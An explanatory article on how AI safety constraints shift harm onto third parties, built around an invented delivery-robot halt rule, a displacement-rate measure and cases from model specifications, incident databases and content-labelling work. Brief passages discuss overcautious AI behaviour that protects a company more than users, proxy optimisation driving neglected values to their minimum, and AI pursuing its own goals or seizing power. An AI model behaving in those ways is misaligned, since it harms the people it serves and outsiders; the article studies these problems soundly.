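# When protective constraints on AI shift costs onto third parties

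## What it means for a protective constraint to shift costs

A protective constraint is a rule, trained habit or technical limit that a developer or operator places on an AI system to keep harm away from particular people or organisations. For example, a chatbot may refuse to disclose what a user told it, and a driverless car may stop when its software cannot interpret the road ahead. Such constraints often work as intended, but they can also leave someone else worse off, as when a stopped robotaxi holds up the traffic behind it. Anyone who builds, buys or audits an AI system may need to find out whether a constraint has moved harm from one group to another, and how much. Economists and safety regulators faced this question long before AI, and most of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from them.

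### The parties and the externality

The protected party is whoever the constraint's designers want to keep from harm. Often this is also a principal, meaning a person or organisation on whose behalf the AI system acts, such as the user who gives it a task or the company that operates it. But if a company forbids its image generator to produce pictures of real children, those children are protected parties even though the system does not act on their behalf. A third party is anyone the system affects who is neither a principal nor protected by the constraint in question. Bystanders and non-users are the usual examples, but another social group or an animal can also be a third party. Who counts as a third party depends on the constraint, so the same pedestrian may be the protected party of a car's braking rule and a third party to its owner's privacy settings.

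An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who did not agree to it and are not compensated or charged for it. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), Arthur Pigou described a person A who, while performing a paid service for B, incidentally helps or harms others, with no payment between A and them. Since A does not bear the cost of the harm, self-interest leads A to do more of the harmful activity than is best for everyone taken together. Ronald Coase later objected that such harm is reciprocal, because sparing the others imposes a cost on A. With an AI system, the operator is usually in A's position and the customer in B's.

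### Separating displacement from other harm

Only some of the harm around a constrained AI system comes from the constraint. In an invented example, a company runs delivery robots that carry groceries along the pavement to customers' doors. While a customer unloads, the robot rolls aside to let people pass and occasionally crushes a foot or a hand. The company adds a halt rule: once a customer opens the lid, the robot must stay where it is until the customer has closed it and stepped back. Pedestrians who meet a robot parked across a narrow pavement now step into the road, where cars and cyclists hit some of them.

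| Injuries a year | Without the halt rule | With the halt rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 60 | 20 | −40 |
| Pedestrians pushed into the road | 15 | 25 | +10 |
| Total | 75 | 45 | −30 |

Fifteen pedestrians a year would be injured even without the rule, because a moving robot also takes up room on the pavement. Those injuries are an externality of the delivery business. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give an example from ordinary manufacturing, Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a brake part whose failure could have injured pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people inside. They expect companies to spend too little on preventing harm to people who are not their customers, since that harm costs the company little. The problem in the Volkswagen case is too little protection, and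 better brakes would make people inside and outside the car safer.

The rule was meant to protect the 20 customers who still get hurt, but it failed them, perhaps because a sensor did not register an open lid. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, describe a similar failure in hiring software. A developer who wants to avoid racial bias removes the variable "race" from the training data, but the system still makes biased decisions using names, addresses and schools that correlate with race. Those decisions harm the applicants the developer meant to protect. A constraint like this needs repair, but on these facts it has not moved harm to anyone new.

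That leaves the ten additional pedestrian injuries. Only these are displacement, meaning harm to third parties that would not have occurred without the constraint. The definition depends on a baseline, which is what would have happened without the constraint. An auditor who only counted pedestrian injuries under the halt rule would find 25 and blame the rule for all of them, though it caused ten. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, makes the same correction for workers who remove asbestos from buildings. The work is dangerous, but the cleanup policy is responsible only for the difference between that danger and the danger of the jobs the workers would otherwise have had. Last year's figure can't simply serve as the baseline either, because if the company had doubled its fleet in the month it introduced the halt rule, pedestrian injuries would probably have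 risen even without the rule.

### The displacement rate

The displacement rate puts the two changes into one number:

displacement rate = harm added to third parties ÷ harm avoided for the protected party

Both quantities must be in the same unit. The halt rule adds 10 pedestrian injuries and prevents 40 customer injuries, so its rate is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25. Total injuries fall by 40 × (1 − 0.25) = 30. At a rate of 1 the total would not change, and above 1 the rule would cause more injuries than it prevented.

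The rate can be negative if people outside the constraint's protection also become safer. Crime prevention researchers call this diffusion of benefits. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing says that displacement is the exception and that diffusion is at least as likely. This is a reason not to assume displacement without evidence, though policing results may not carry over to software.

AI research has no standard measure of this kind, and the displacement rate is a working definition. Climate economists use a ratio of the same form. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, defines carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that take action, divided by the reduction inside them. A leakage rate above 100% would mean that one region's climate policy had raised global emissions.

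Wiener cites a US government count, published in 1997, that found passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. If we treat adults as the protected party, the rate is 32 ÷ 164, or about 0.2 child deaths per life saved.

The same is true of the robots. At a rate of 0.25, total injuries fall, but ten pedestrians a year are hurt who otherwise would not have been, and they may not be customers of the grocery service. Comparing injury totals is not enough to decide whether that is acceptable.

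The displacement rate can also mislead about the size of the harm. Counting injuries gives a bruised hand the same weight as a collision with a car. If a road injury is on average more than four times as bad as a customer's injury, the halt rule does more harm than good. At five times as bad, the rate becomes 50 ÷ 40, or 1.25. The rate also doesn't show scale, since one injury added for four avoided gives the same 0.25 as ten thousand added for forty thousand avoided. And a constraint that prevents nothing has no displacement rate, because the denominator is zero, even if it injures many third parties. The two underlying numbers should therefore always accompany the rate.

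### Four kinds of risk tradeoff

Displacement is one kind of side effect. In *Risk versus Risk* (1995), John Graham and Jonathan Wiener examined health and environmental rules that reduce one danger and create another. They called the danger a rule is meant to reduce the target risk, and any danger the attempt creates a countervailing risk. They sorted tradeoffs by whether the countervailing risk is of the same type as the target risk and whether it falls on the same population. The grid below uses the layout reproduced in Rascoff and Revesz's *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002), filled in with hypothetical examples involving the delivery robots.

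| | Same type of risk | Different type of risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Same population** | Risk offset: customers injure themselves tripping over the halted robot | Risk substitution: food spoils in the halted robot and customers fall ill |
| **Different population** | Risk transfer: pedestrians are injured in the road | Risk transformation: wheelchair users cannot get past and miss medical appointments |

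Only risk transfer and risk transformation affect a new population, so only they can count as displacement. Offsets and substitutions may be serious, but they fall on the people the rule was supposed to help. The displacement rate is easiest to apply to a transfer, where injuries can be compared with injuries. For a transformation, someone must first decide how many missed appointments are as bad as one crushed hand, and the rate is only as reliable as that judgement.

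*The low‐carbon risk society* (Sovacool, 2024) applied the typology to 75 examples from the published literature. A factory that cleans up its toxic air emissions by producing hazardous waste moves the chemical risk from people near the factory to people near the landfill, which is a transfer. Closing the factory protects the neighbours' lungs but puts the workers out of their jobs, which is a transformation. Sovacool counted 14 transfers and 17 transformations, so 31 of the 75 tradeoffs put a risk on a new population. He chose the examples for their variety, so the proportion doesn't show how often this happens in general.

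Which cell a case belongs in depends on how finely the analyst divides the population. On the driver's side, airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers. Drivers received both the benefit and the harm, so this was a risk offset. On the passenger side, it was a transfer if adults and children are separate populations, and an offset if all passengers are one group. Similarly, the robot company could say its halt rule protects "the public", which would put customers and pedestrians in one population. The ten road injuries would then count as an offset, and the report would no longer show any displacement, even though pedestrians would be no safer. Readers should be suspicious when a report describes the protected party more broadly than the group the rule actually protects.

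Graham and Wiener also explained why regulators overlook people in the bottom row. According to Esty's (1996) summary in *What's the Risk in Risk?*, a regulator can easily disregard a harm that is spread thinly over many people or falls outside the regulator's mandate. The risk then falls on a "forgotten group" and becomes an externality in Pigou's sense. Displacement is not the same as an externality, however. If the robot company fully compensated every injured pedestrian, the rule would still have displaced ten injuries, although much of the externality would be gone.

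Rascoff and Revesz object that this kind of analysis is biased against regulation because it looks for unexpected harms and ignores unexpected benefits. One of their examples is limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust, which were meant to clean the air but also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, replies that the 1995 book did call for counting both harms and co-benefits. Both sides thus agree that a fair analysis counts both, whether or not past analyses have done so. The numerator of the displacement rate therefore has to be a net figure. If the halt rule put 14 more pedestrians in hospital and spared 4 whom a moving robot would have knocked down, the added harm is 10.

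### Direct and social alignment

In AI research, alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people want it to pursue. Korinek and Balwit point out that much of the alignment literature does not specify which people. They call a system directly aligned if its goals are consistent with those of its operator, whether or not it imposes externalities on others. A socially aligned system pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

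Korinek and Balwit describe a recommendation model that a developer named Mark builds to maximise engagement on a social network. The model succeeds, but political polarisation rises sharply, and Mark changes nothing when he finds out. Direct alignment is intact because the system does exactly what its operator wants, but social alignment has failed. In a variant, Mark is dismayed by the polarisation, and Korinek and Balwit class this as a failure of direct alignment because he gave the system a goal too narrow to express everything he cared about. The model and its effects are the same in both versions, and only Mark's attitude differs.

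This is why success at direct alignment does not ensure social alignment. An operator's goals include outsiders' welfare only as far as the operator cares about it, and making the system pursue those goals more reliably does not change them. A delivery robot that obeys its halt rule perfectly will block the pavement every time the rule is triggered. The same is true of loyalty, an AI system's disposition to advance its principal's interests over those of others it deals with, since a more loyal agent may serve its principal better at other people's expense. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that techniques that give people fine-grained control over an AI system may reduce the risk that the system seizes power but increase the risk that a malicious person uses it to cause a catastrophe.

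The distinction also affects the remedy. If the robot company is distressed to learn about the pedestrians, its engineers can rewrite the rule. If it knows and does not mind, engineering that better serves its goals will not help, and pressure has to come from outside, through law, social norms or the market.

A socially aligned AI system may still impose losses on third parties. Korinek and Balwit note that a company's system may take customers from a rival, at a large cost to the rival, and still be socially aligned, because society permits competition. They ask that the system's choices respect the rankings on which society broadly agrees. Such agreement is often incomplete. Nearly everyone would prefer 45 injuries to 75 if the same people were at risk either way, but reasonable people may disagree about whether to spare 40 customers by injuring 10 pedestrians. Where society has no settled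 ranking, the robot's designers cannot use the definition of social alignment to decide.

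## Listing who a constraint protects and who it leaves out

An auditor who forgets about pedestrians will never count the ten road injuries that the delivery robot's halt rule causes. Checking a constraint therefore starts with working out whom it could affect. This needs no data, and an auditor can do it before anyone uses the system:

1. Write down the trigger, meaning the condition that sets the constraint off.
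2. Write down the action the constraint forces on the system, including anything the system stops doing.
3. Name the beneficiary, which is the protected party.
4. List everyone the action touches, and mark each as a principal, a protected party or a third party.

The halt rule's trigger is a sensor reading that the lid is open, so a faulty sensor could stop a robot with no customer nearby. The forced action is standing still, and the beneficiary is the customer who is unloading.

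The fourth step takes the most work. Pedestrians are easy to think of, but a pedestrian who steps into the road also endangers the cyclist who swerves, and a dog walker takes the dog into the road too. It helps to ask who else wanted what the constraint takes up or withholds (here, the pavement) and whose work makes the constraint possible.

The procedure also works for chatbots. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of a library assistant whose developer has told it to output any book in full (OpenAI, 2025). The model should refuse a user's request for a whole book and offer a summary instead. The trigger is the request for the text, the action is the refusal, and the beneficiary is the author. The user and the library lose something, but they are principals, so their loss is not displacement.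 If the user is a teacher who wanted the text for a class, the pupils are third parties.

A constraint may benefit others besides its stated beneficiary. One of the aims in the same document is to protect OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm", so the company also gains from a rule against copying books. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, discusses a rule of always recommending professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics. It warns that a model that learned to do this even when it didn't help the user might come to care more about covering itself than about the person. An auditor should record who actually benefits as well as who is supposed to. Otherwise the auditor may credit the constraint with protecting users when it mostly saved the company from embarrassment.

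### The four-party model

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) describes alignment as a relationship among four parties: the user, the AI assistant, its developer and society. It defines an assistant as misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense, for example by serving its user in ways that harm society. The assistant is included as a party because it might pursue goals of its own.

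The model is useful because it prompts the auditor to look beyond the user and the company, but "society" is too broad a category. For the halt rule, it would put pedestrians, shopkeepers and taxpayers in a single row, where a serious harm to a few people could be obscured by small benefits to many.

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, offer a finer division. They sort those who do not directly or intentionally interact with a system into individuals, organisations, communities and society at large. All of these categories are human, so animals need a row of their own. Workers whose labour makes the constraint possible also deserve one, since they are easy to mistake for part of the company. With those additions, the list for the halt rule might look like this:

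| Party | Who it could be |
|---|---|
| User | The customer unloading groceries (protected) |
| Developer or operator | The robot company |
| Other individuals | Pedestrians, wheelchair users, cyclists, drivers |
| Other organisations | A shop whose door the robot blocks |
| Communities | Residents of streets with narrow pavements |
| Society at large | Taxpayers who fund the treatment of injuries |
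| Animals | Dogs whose owners lead them into the road |
| Workers behind the constraint | People who labelled images to train the lid sensor |

Not every row will matter. The people who labelled pictures of lids probably came to no harm, and the auditor can quickly cross them off. The list includes labellers because for some other constraints, such as a filter for violent text, they may be the worst affected.

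### How two companies' documents treat outsiders

Anthropic and OpenAI both mention third parties in their documents on model behaviour. In Anthropic's document, Askell and colleagues distinguish principals, whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from people whose interests it should give weight to, such as third parties in a conversation. In a negotiation, for instance, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests.

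Askell and colleagues also compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect others. Building codes protect neighbours and later occupants whom the contractor may never meet, so the comparison includes people well outside the conversation. The constitution counts non-human beings among those who can be harmed, so an auditor of a Claude product has good reason to fill in the row for animals.

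OpenAI's current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company reorganised the guidance around five values, including harm minimisation and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Care includes attending to the circumstances of "those affected". Neither phrase limits concern to users, but harm to a group is hard to foresee if nobody has thought of the group, which makes a good list of affected parties more important.

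The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec was more specific in places. OpenAI wanted to prevent "serious harm to users or others", and it told models to favour approaches that cause little disruption to users and non-users. It also named third parties among the stakeholders whose likely goals should guide how a model interprets its instructions. But it barred models from acting as enforcers of law or morality, and from acting directly to benefit humanity unless explicitly instructed to. Third parties' interests therefore mostly limited how a model carried out its task. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the new one similar in philosophy and in practice. The 2025 wording is therefore probably still a fair guide to the company's approach, though an audit should use the text in force.

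OpenAI changes the Spec often. Its *Model Release Notes* date the principle about side effects to September 2025, when the company was adapting the Spec to agents that act in the world. The updates of October and December 2025 and August 2026 were mainly about users, covering mental distress, emotional reliance on the assistant and the needs of teenagers. These are serious problems, and users and their parents are well placed to complain about them.

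A constraint's wording can determine which animals it protects. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI's rule on dangerous information covers activities that are illicit, "could harm people or property", or could lead to critical or large-scale harm. The rule covers harm to a farmer's cow because the cow is property, but it covers harm to a wild fox only if the activity is illegal or the harm is very large.

The documents are evidence of whom the developers meant to consider, but both companies acknowledge that their models do not always behave as described. An auditor still has to find out how the deployed system affects those people. The documents also don't include the fourth step for any particular constraint. Askell and colleagues say that unhelpfulness is never trivially safe and that failing to help usually has a downside. That is an important admission, but who bears the downside depends on what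 the system refused to do.

### What incident records show

A company can use records of past harm to identify parties that nobody there had thought of. Li and colleagues took 499 incidents involving generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) from two public databases. Two researchers read the reports and recorded what harm occurred, what had gone wrong and up to two harmed groups for each incident.

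Most of the incidents harmed people or organisations that had not interacted with the system. Harms to autonomy, such as impersonation, were the most common category, and in all but one case they affected someone other than the user. Malicious use contributed to 198 of the 499 incidents. In several of these, criminals defrauded companies by using AI to impersonate senior executives. Other victims included editors at some magazines, who received so many low-quality AI-generated submissions that they closed their online submission portals. A list made from a writing assistant's specification would be unlikely to include them.

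An earlier study by Velázquez and colleagues found the opposite. It covered 639 incidents involving many kinds of AI systems, and in the vast majority the person harmed was the one directly interacting with the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the technology, citing a study of speech generators that also found that most of the harm fell on people who had not used them. This is plausible, since a user can use a fake video against anyone. But Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify the incidents, while Li and colleagues did it by hand, so some of the difference may come from the classification method. It isn't safe to assume that either result will hold for a new product.

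Both datasets also suffer from reporting bias, because an incident gets into a public database only if someone notices it, connects it to AI and publishes it. Li and colleagues suspect that their sources contain too many sensational cases, such as deepfakes, and too few problems with the design of safety guardrails, which companies have little incentive to report. Harm that builds up slowly is also likely to be missing. If a robot forces a wheelchair user to take a longer route every morning, there is no single event to report. An auditor can use the databases to add parties to a list, but shouldn't remove a party just because the databases contain no incident about it.

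Neither study measures displacement. When a criminal uses a voice generator to defraud a company, the harm comes from misuse, and a stricter constraint might have prevented it. Displacement would be easiest to spot in Li and colleagues' category "failure of safety guardrails", which they applied to 13 incidents. That category includes both safety features that created a new problem and features that simply failed, and only the first kind could be displacement. The dataset also probably underreports such cases.

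### Animals

Companies learn about many faults from users' complaints and ratings, so they can easily overlook groups whose experience doesn't show up in that feedback. Animals can't complain, and people who label training data do so as workers rather than users.

In one of the 499 incidents, a chatbot convinced a user to have their dog put down. Li and colleagues assumed the worst case, that the decision was wrong, and coded the user as having suffered significant harm. The dog does not count as a harmed party because the scheme covers only human stakeholders. That limit is reasonable for a study about people, but anyone who used its data to look for harm to animals would undercount it.

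*What do Large Language Models Say About Animals?* (Kanepajs et al., 2025) presents AnimalHarmBench, a test of how language models write about animals. It contains 1,850 questions drawn from the titles of Reddit posts and 2,500 synthetic questions that combine 50 categories of animal with 50 scenarios. A language model judges whether each answer is likely to increase or decrease harm to animals, and the researchers corrected for models' tendency to rate their own answers favourably. They found significant differences between leading models, kinds of animal and scenarios, so an average score could hide poor treatment of a particular species.

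In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), Jotautaitė and colleagues tested whether models discriminate by species. On a benchmark of 1,003 items, models reliably recognised speciesist statements but rarely condemned them. The models expressed slightly less explicit speciesism than people, but were more likely than people to save one human over several animals when forced to choose. When asked to write freely, they often normalised or rationalised harm to farmed animals but refused to do so for other animals.

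These results suggest that the habits developers train into models protect some animals less than others, and some hardly at all. This is evidence of neglect but not of a shift, because neither study compared the same model with and without a particular protective constraint. A model that refuses to justify cruelty to dogs but helps justify cruelty to pigs has a gap in its protection. To show a shift, a study would have to find that the rule about dogs had made things worse for pigs.

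In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving, one of which can shift harm from one party to another. When a crash is unavoidable despite every technical precaution, the car's programming must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. The rule's trigger, forced action and beneficiary are all explicit. Suppose a car without this rule would swerve away from a deer and hit a cyclist, while a car with the rule would hit the deer. In that case the rule moves the harm from the cyclist to the deer, as intended.

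Most people would probably accept that ranking, but it should still appear in the audit. The commission's rule shows the direction of the shift but not its size. If crashes that force a choice between a person and an animal are very rare, the rule may make almost no difference to animals. They are probably affected far more by how a car responds to them when no person is in danger, which the rule doesn't cover.

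### Workers who label harmful content

Before a content filter can block violent or abusive text, workers have to read examples and label them so that a model can learn to recognise such text. The filter protects users from this material but not the workers who label it.

In January 2023, *TIME* reported on Kenyan workers who had labelled text for OpenAI through a contractor called Sama. The labels helped to build a tool for detecting toxic content, including descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder and torture. *TIME* put the workers' take-home pay at roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts set Sama's rate at $12.50 an hour. All four workers *TIME* interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally, and one described recurring visions after reading a graphic passage. Sama disputed parts of this account, saying that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax and had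 to label far fewer passages per shift than they claimed.

Four interviews show that the harm occurs but not how common it is. More medical evidence is available for a related job. According to court filings made public in December 2024 in a case against Meta and Sama, a Kenyan psychiatrist diagnosed more than 140 former Facebook moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder, mostly severe. The moderators were suing over their working conditions, so they may have been in worse health than moderators in general, and they reviewed social media posts rather than labelling text for an AI filter. In 2025 the labour rights organisation Equidem also described anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress among data labellers and moderators in several countries. It relied on workers' own accounts, which don't establish the overall rate either.

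Of the cases in this section, this is the clearest evidence that harm was actually shifted onto third parties. The workers read the material because the filter needed their labels, and they are neither its principals nor the people it protects. But as with the asbestos workers discussed earlier, the amount of harm shifted depends on what they would otherwise have been doing. The filter added little harm if a labeller would otherwise have moderated social media posts for similar pay, but much more if the alternative was ordinary office work. Calculating a displacement rate would also require an estimate, in the same unit, of the distress that users were spared, and none of these sources gives one.

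A company might answer that the workers agreed to the job and received wages. Whether the harm is an externality may depend on what the workers knew when they signed up and whether their pay reflected the risk. Either way, they stay on the list, as a pedestrian who received compensation would.

### How parties go missing

Copying the parties from the product's own specification is the quickest way to make a list, but it tends to produce a list of customers and suppliers. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec defines the assistant, the developer and the user, among other terms, but it doesn't define third parties, although it later mentions them and non-users. An auditor who used only the definitions would miss everyone outside the conversation.

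Published research has gaps too. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 papers on AI safety, 246 (11.3%) mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of papers on AI ethics. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. About 1% of the safety papers studied people, and 0.4% audited a system. Almost all relied on automated measurements of models, which can't show that a constraint has hurt someone who never interacts with the model.

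Part of this contrast follows from Silva's definitions, which assign most research on discrimination to ethics. Silva acknowledges this, and so also recorded each abstract's vocabulary, independently of the paper's class. Some papers may also discuss affected groups only in the main text. Even so, an auditor who searched only the safety literature would be likely to miss harms to racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. Silva found studies showing that detoxification methods, hate-speech classifiers and alignment training can harm these users, but the papers frame these side effects of safety measures as ethics.

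A third approach is to ask people to attack the constraint. Yu, Hoggenmueller and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering Design-Policy Collaboration through Contestation*, tried this in a two-hour workshop on autonomous vehicles with 12 researchers in human-computer interaction. They divided each of two groups into designers and policy makers. Each side proposed a remedy for the same imagined problem, then tried to break the other side's proposal. The designers, for example, had to comply with the policy while introducing a new harm.

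One group imagined a corrupt police officer with an autonomous patrol car. The designers proposed linking police cars through a central network, and the policy makers responded by requiring every car to keep a stable connection to operate. This requirement appeared to support the design but could have excluded rural areas with poor coverage. Rural residents had no part in the original problem and became involved only when someone tested the solution. Yu and colleagues report that in both groups the proposals moved harm to other people, later times or other infrastructure instead of removing it.

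The workshop is weak evidence about how often this happens in practice. The scenarios were invented, including the other group's story of a child adopted by a street-cleaning vehicle, and the participants had instructions to find new harms. The workshop is still an easy, repeatable way to generate names for a list. It would probably work better with a more varied group, since 12 researchers from one field are likely to share blind spots. For the halt rule, the company could invite a wheelchair user, a cyclist and someone who walks dogs.

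Some parties that come up this way will turn out not to matter, and deciding how much weight a system should give to the rest is a separate task. Until someone has checked a party, the auditor should keep it on the list and write "unknown" beside it, because a later reader could take a blank to mean no harm.

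## Predicting where the cost will go

A list of affected parties doesn't show which of them a constraint will hurt. An auditor who predicts this before collecting data knows where to look and is less likely to blame the constraint for a change that had another cause. A constraint can hurt third parties in at least four ways. It may use up something they also need, or lead someone who means harm to choose a different victim. The people it protects may become less careful. And if it makes a system safer for its buyers, they may use the system more, which exposes more outsiders to it.

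### A shared resource

The delivery robot's halt rule hurts pedestrians because robots and pedestrians share the pavement. Other constraints use money, road space or engineers' time that outsiders also need. A theorem about AI systems with incomplete goals helps explain why outsiders tend to be left with less.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a human who wants a robot to improve the world but cannot list everything she cares about. They describe the world by L attributes, each of which she would like more of. The robot pursues a proxy, meaning an objective that mentions only some of the attributes. The theorem rests on four assumptions:

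- All attributes draw on a common limit. A state of the world s is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so more of anything uses up some of the limit.
- Each attribute k has a lowest possible value, b_k.
- The proxy is continuous, rises with every attribute it mentions and ignores the others.
- The robot keeps improving the proxy towards the best feasible value, and the world settles at some state s*.

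Under these assumptions, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum, so s*_k = b_k.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the world settles with some omitted attribute above its minimum. The robot could lower that attribute slightly and use the freed part of the common limit to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. The new state would be feasible and would score higher on the proxy, so the optimisation can't have ended at the old state. The robot needs no hostility towards the omitted attribute to do this, because lowering it doesn't reduce the proxy score.

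Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the proxy includes only the first two. Total utility rises at first, then levels off and falls below its starting point. The same happens whichever two attributes the designers choose for the proxy.

In this model, the principal cares about every attribute. But the proof doesn't use the principal's preferences, so it also holds if an omitted attribute is a stranger's welfare. If pedestrian safety competes with deliveries for pavement space and the robots' objective leaves safety out, full optimisation will drive it to its minimum.

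How much this matters depends on how low the minimum is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a second result for worlds in which any large enough change is either impossible or undesirable. Optimising an incomplete proxy eventually brings the human's utility down to any level she names, or below it, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. An auditor can often check how far the attribute can fall. Pedestrians will lose little even at their minimum if the worst outcome is a wait of a few seconds, but they may lose a great deal if they have to step into traffic.

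Adding the missing attribute to the proxy may not be enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) studies proxies that rise with every attribute the human cares about but may trade them off at different rates. The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. If the feasible states are bounded, a proxy of this kind that reduces human value to a given level or lower exists exactly when some point on the frontier has a value at or below that level. Some such proxy therefore leads to the worst point on the frontier. In the paper's example, the proxy for a restaurant's AI agent includes both meals served and customer satisfaction, but the agent gives up satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

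The result shows that such proxies exist but, as Cross and colleagues make clear, not how likely training is to produce one. It is still a reason to ask for more detail when a company says its system "takes pedestrians into account", because a very small weight on pedestrians would make that statement true.

#### Adding a protective rule

Neither theorem includes a protective constraint, but a small invented example can. The operator of a driverless taxi service has 10 units of engineering effort. It divides them among its own projects (p), the safety of riders (x) and the safety of outsiders such as pedestrians (y), and it maximises

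ln p + 0.25 ln y

Because of the logarithms, each further unit is worth less than the one before. The operator gives outsiders a weight of 0.25, perhaps because accidents in the street bring bad publicity. Riders do not appear in the objective, so they get nothing, as the first theorem predicts. The operator does best when one more unit would be worth the same in either remaining use, which means 1/p = 0.25/y, or p = 4y. With 10 units to divide, p = 8 and y = 2.

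A regulator now requires the operator to spend 5 units on rider safety. Five units remain, and the operator divides them in the same ratio, so p = 4 and y = 1. If a unit of effort prevents the same amount of harm wherever the operator spends it, riders are better off by 5 and outsiders worse off by 1. The displacement rate is 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2.

| | Operator's projects (p) | Riders (x) | Outsiders (y) |
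|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Rule for riders | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Rule for riders, and a floor of 2 for outsiders | 3 | 5 | 2 |

The last row adds a floor, a second rule that outsiders must get at least 2 units. Riders get the same protection as before, and the operator bears the whole loss.

An operator that gave outsiders no weight would start at p = 10 and y = 0. The rule for riders would then take all 5 units from the operator's projects, because outsiders had none to lose. The displacement rate would be zero even though outsiders were as badly off as they could be. In general, if the operator gives outsiders a weight of w, they receive w ÷ (1 + w) of what the rule leaves, and the displacement rate is the same fraction. At w = 1 the rate is 0.5, but outsiders still have 2.5 units after the rule, compared with 1 unit in the table. A high rate can therefore mean that the operator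 had been treating outsiders fairly well. An auditor should report how much protection outsiders have left as well as how much they lost.

The rate also depends on what the operator gives up first when resources are short. Suppose it maximised p + 2 ln y instead. It would again start at p = 8 and y = 2, but under the rule it would keep y at 2 and cut its own projects to 3, so nothing would shift to outsiders. If it maximised 8 ln p + y, it would start from the same point but cut the outsiders' share to zero, giving a displacement rate of 0.4. An auditor can't tell from the initial split which of these operators a company resembles. The cuts the company made the last time its budget shrank are probably better evidence.

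A constraint can shift costs by this route only if it uses up a scarce resource that outsiders had been sharing without any part reserved for them. Their share should fall when the constraint takes effect, and fall most where the resource is scarcest. If the halt rule is hurting pedestrians by blocking the pavement, injuries should rise on narrow pavements and hardly change on wide ones. A similar rise on both would suggest another cause.

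### Diversion to another victim

Some constraints protect people from someone who means them harm, such as a thief or a fraudster, who may respond by picking another victim. Economists have worked out when to expect this from thieves, and it depends largely on what the thief can see.

Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, compares visible precautions, such as iron bars on a window, with hidden ones, such as a safe that a burglar can't detect from the street. A household chooses its level of precautions, x, to minimise its expected loss plus the cost of the precautions:

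p × s(x) + x

Here p is the probability of a break-in and s(x) is the amount a burglar would take, which falls as x rises. Bars reduce both p and s, because a burglar who sees them may go to another house and one who breaks in anyway has less time to steal. Shavell calls the reduction in p the diversion effect. A hidden safe reduces only s, since a burglar can't avoid a safe without knowing where it is. Households therefore take more precautions when those precautions are visible to burglars.

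When many people take hidden precautions such as safes, burglars learn from experience that burglary pays less everywhere and do less of it, which protects people without safes too. But one more safe makes almost no difference to the general level of burglary, so a household deciding alone will ignore this effect, and households buy fewer safes than they would if they decided together. With visible precautions such as bars, they may buy more or fewer than they would together, because each household gains from diverting burglars to its neighbours but ignores its contribution to general deterrence. If every house has bars, nobody can expect to divert burglars this way. Shavell credits Clotfelter (1978) with observing earlier that an individual victim and victims as a group can have different incentives.

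Shavell does not count the theft itself as a social cost, because it only transfers goods from one person to another. An audit of displacement has to include it, however, because the purpose is to identify who bears the loss.

#### Hidden and advertised car trackers

Lojack, a radio transmitter hidden in a car, allows an unusual comparison of the two cases. If the car is stolen, the transmitter can be switched on remotely and trackers can follow the signal. In the United States, nothing on the outside of a car showed that it had Lojack, but in Mexico, an agreement between Ford and the company selling Lojack made it common knowledge which cars had it.

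Ayres and Levitt (1998) studied the American case in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*. The data covered 57 cities with more than 250,000 people from 1981 to 1994, according to *Lojack*, a set of university lecture slides about the study. Lojack needed the cooperation of local police, so it entered one market at a time, which let Ayres and Levitt compare car theft in markets with and without it. Car theft fell sharply where Lojack was available, while other crime hardly changed, so a general fall in crime probably doesn't explain the drop.

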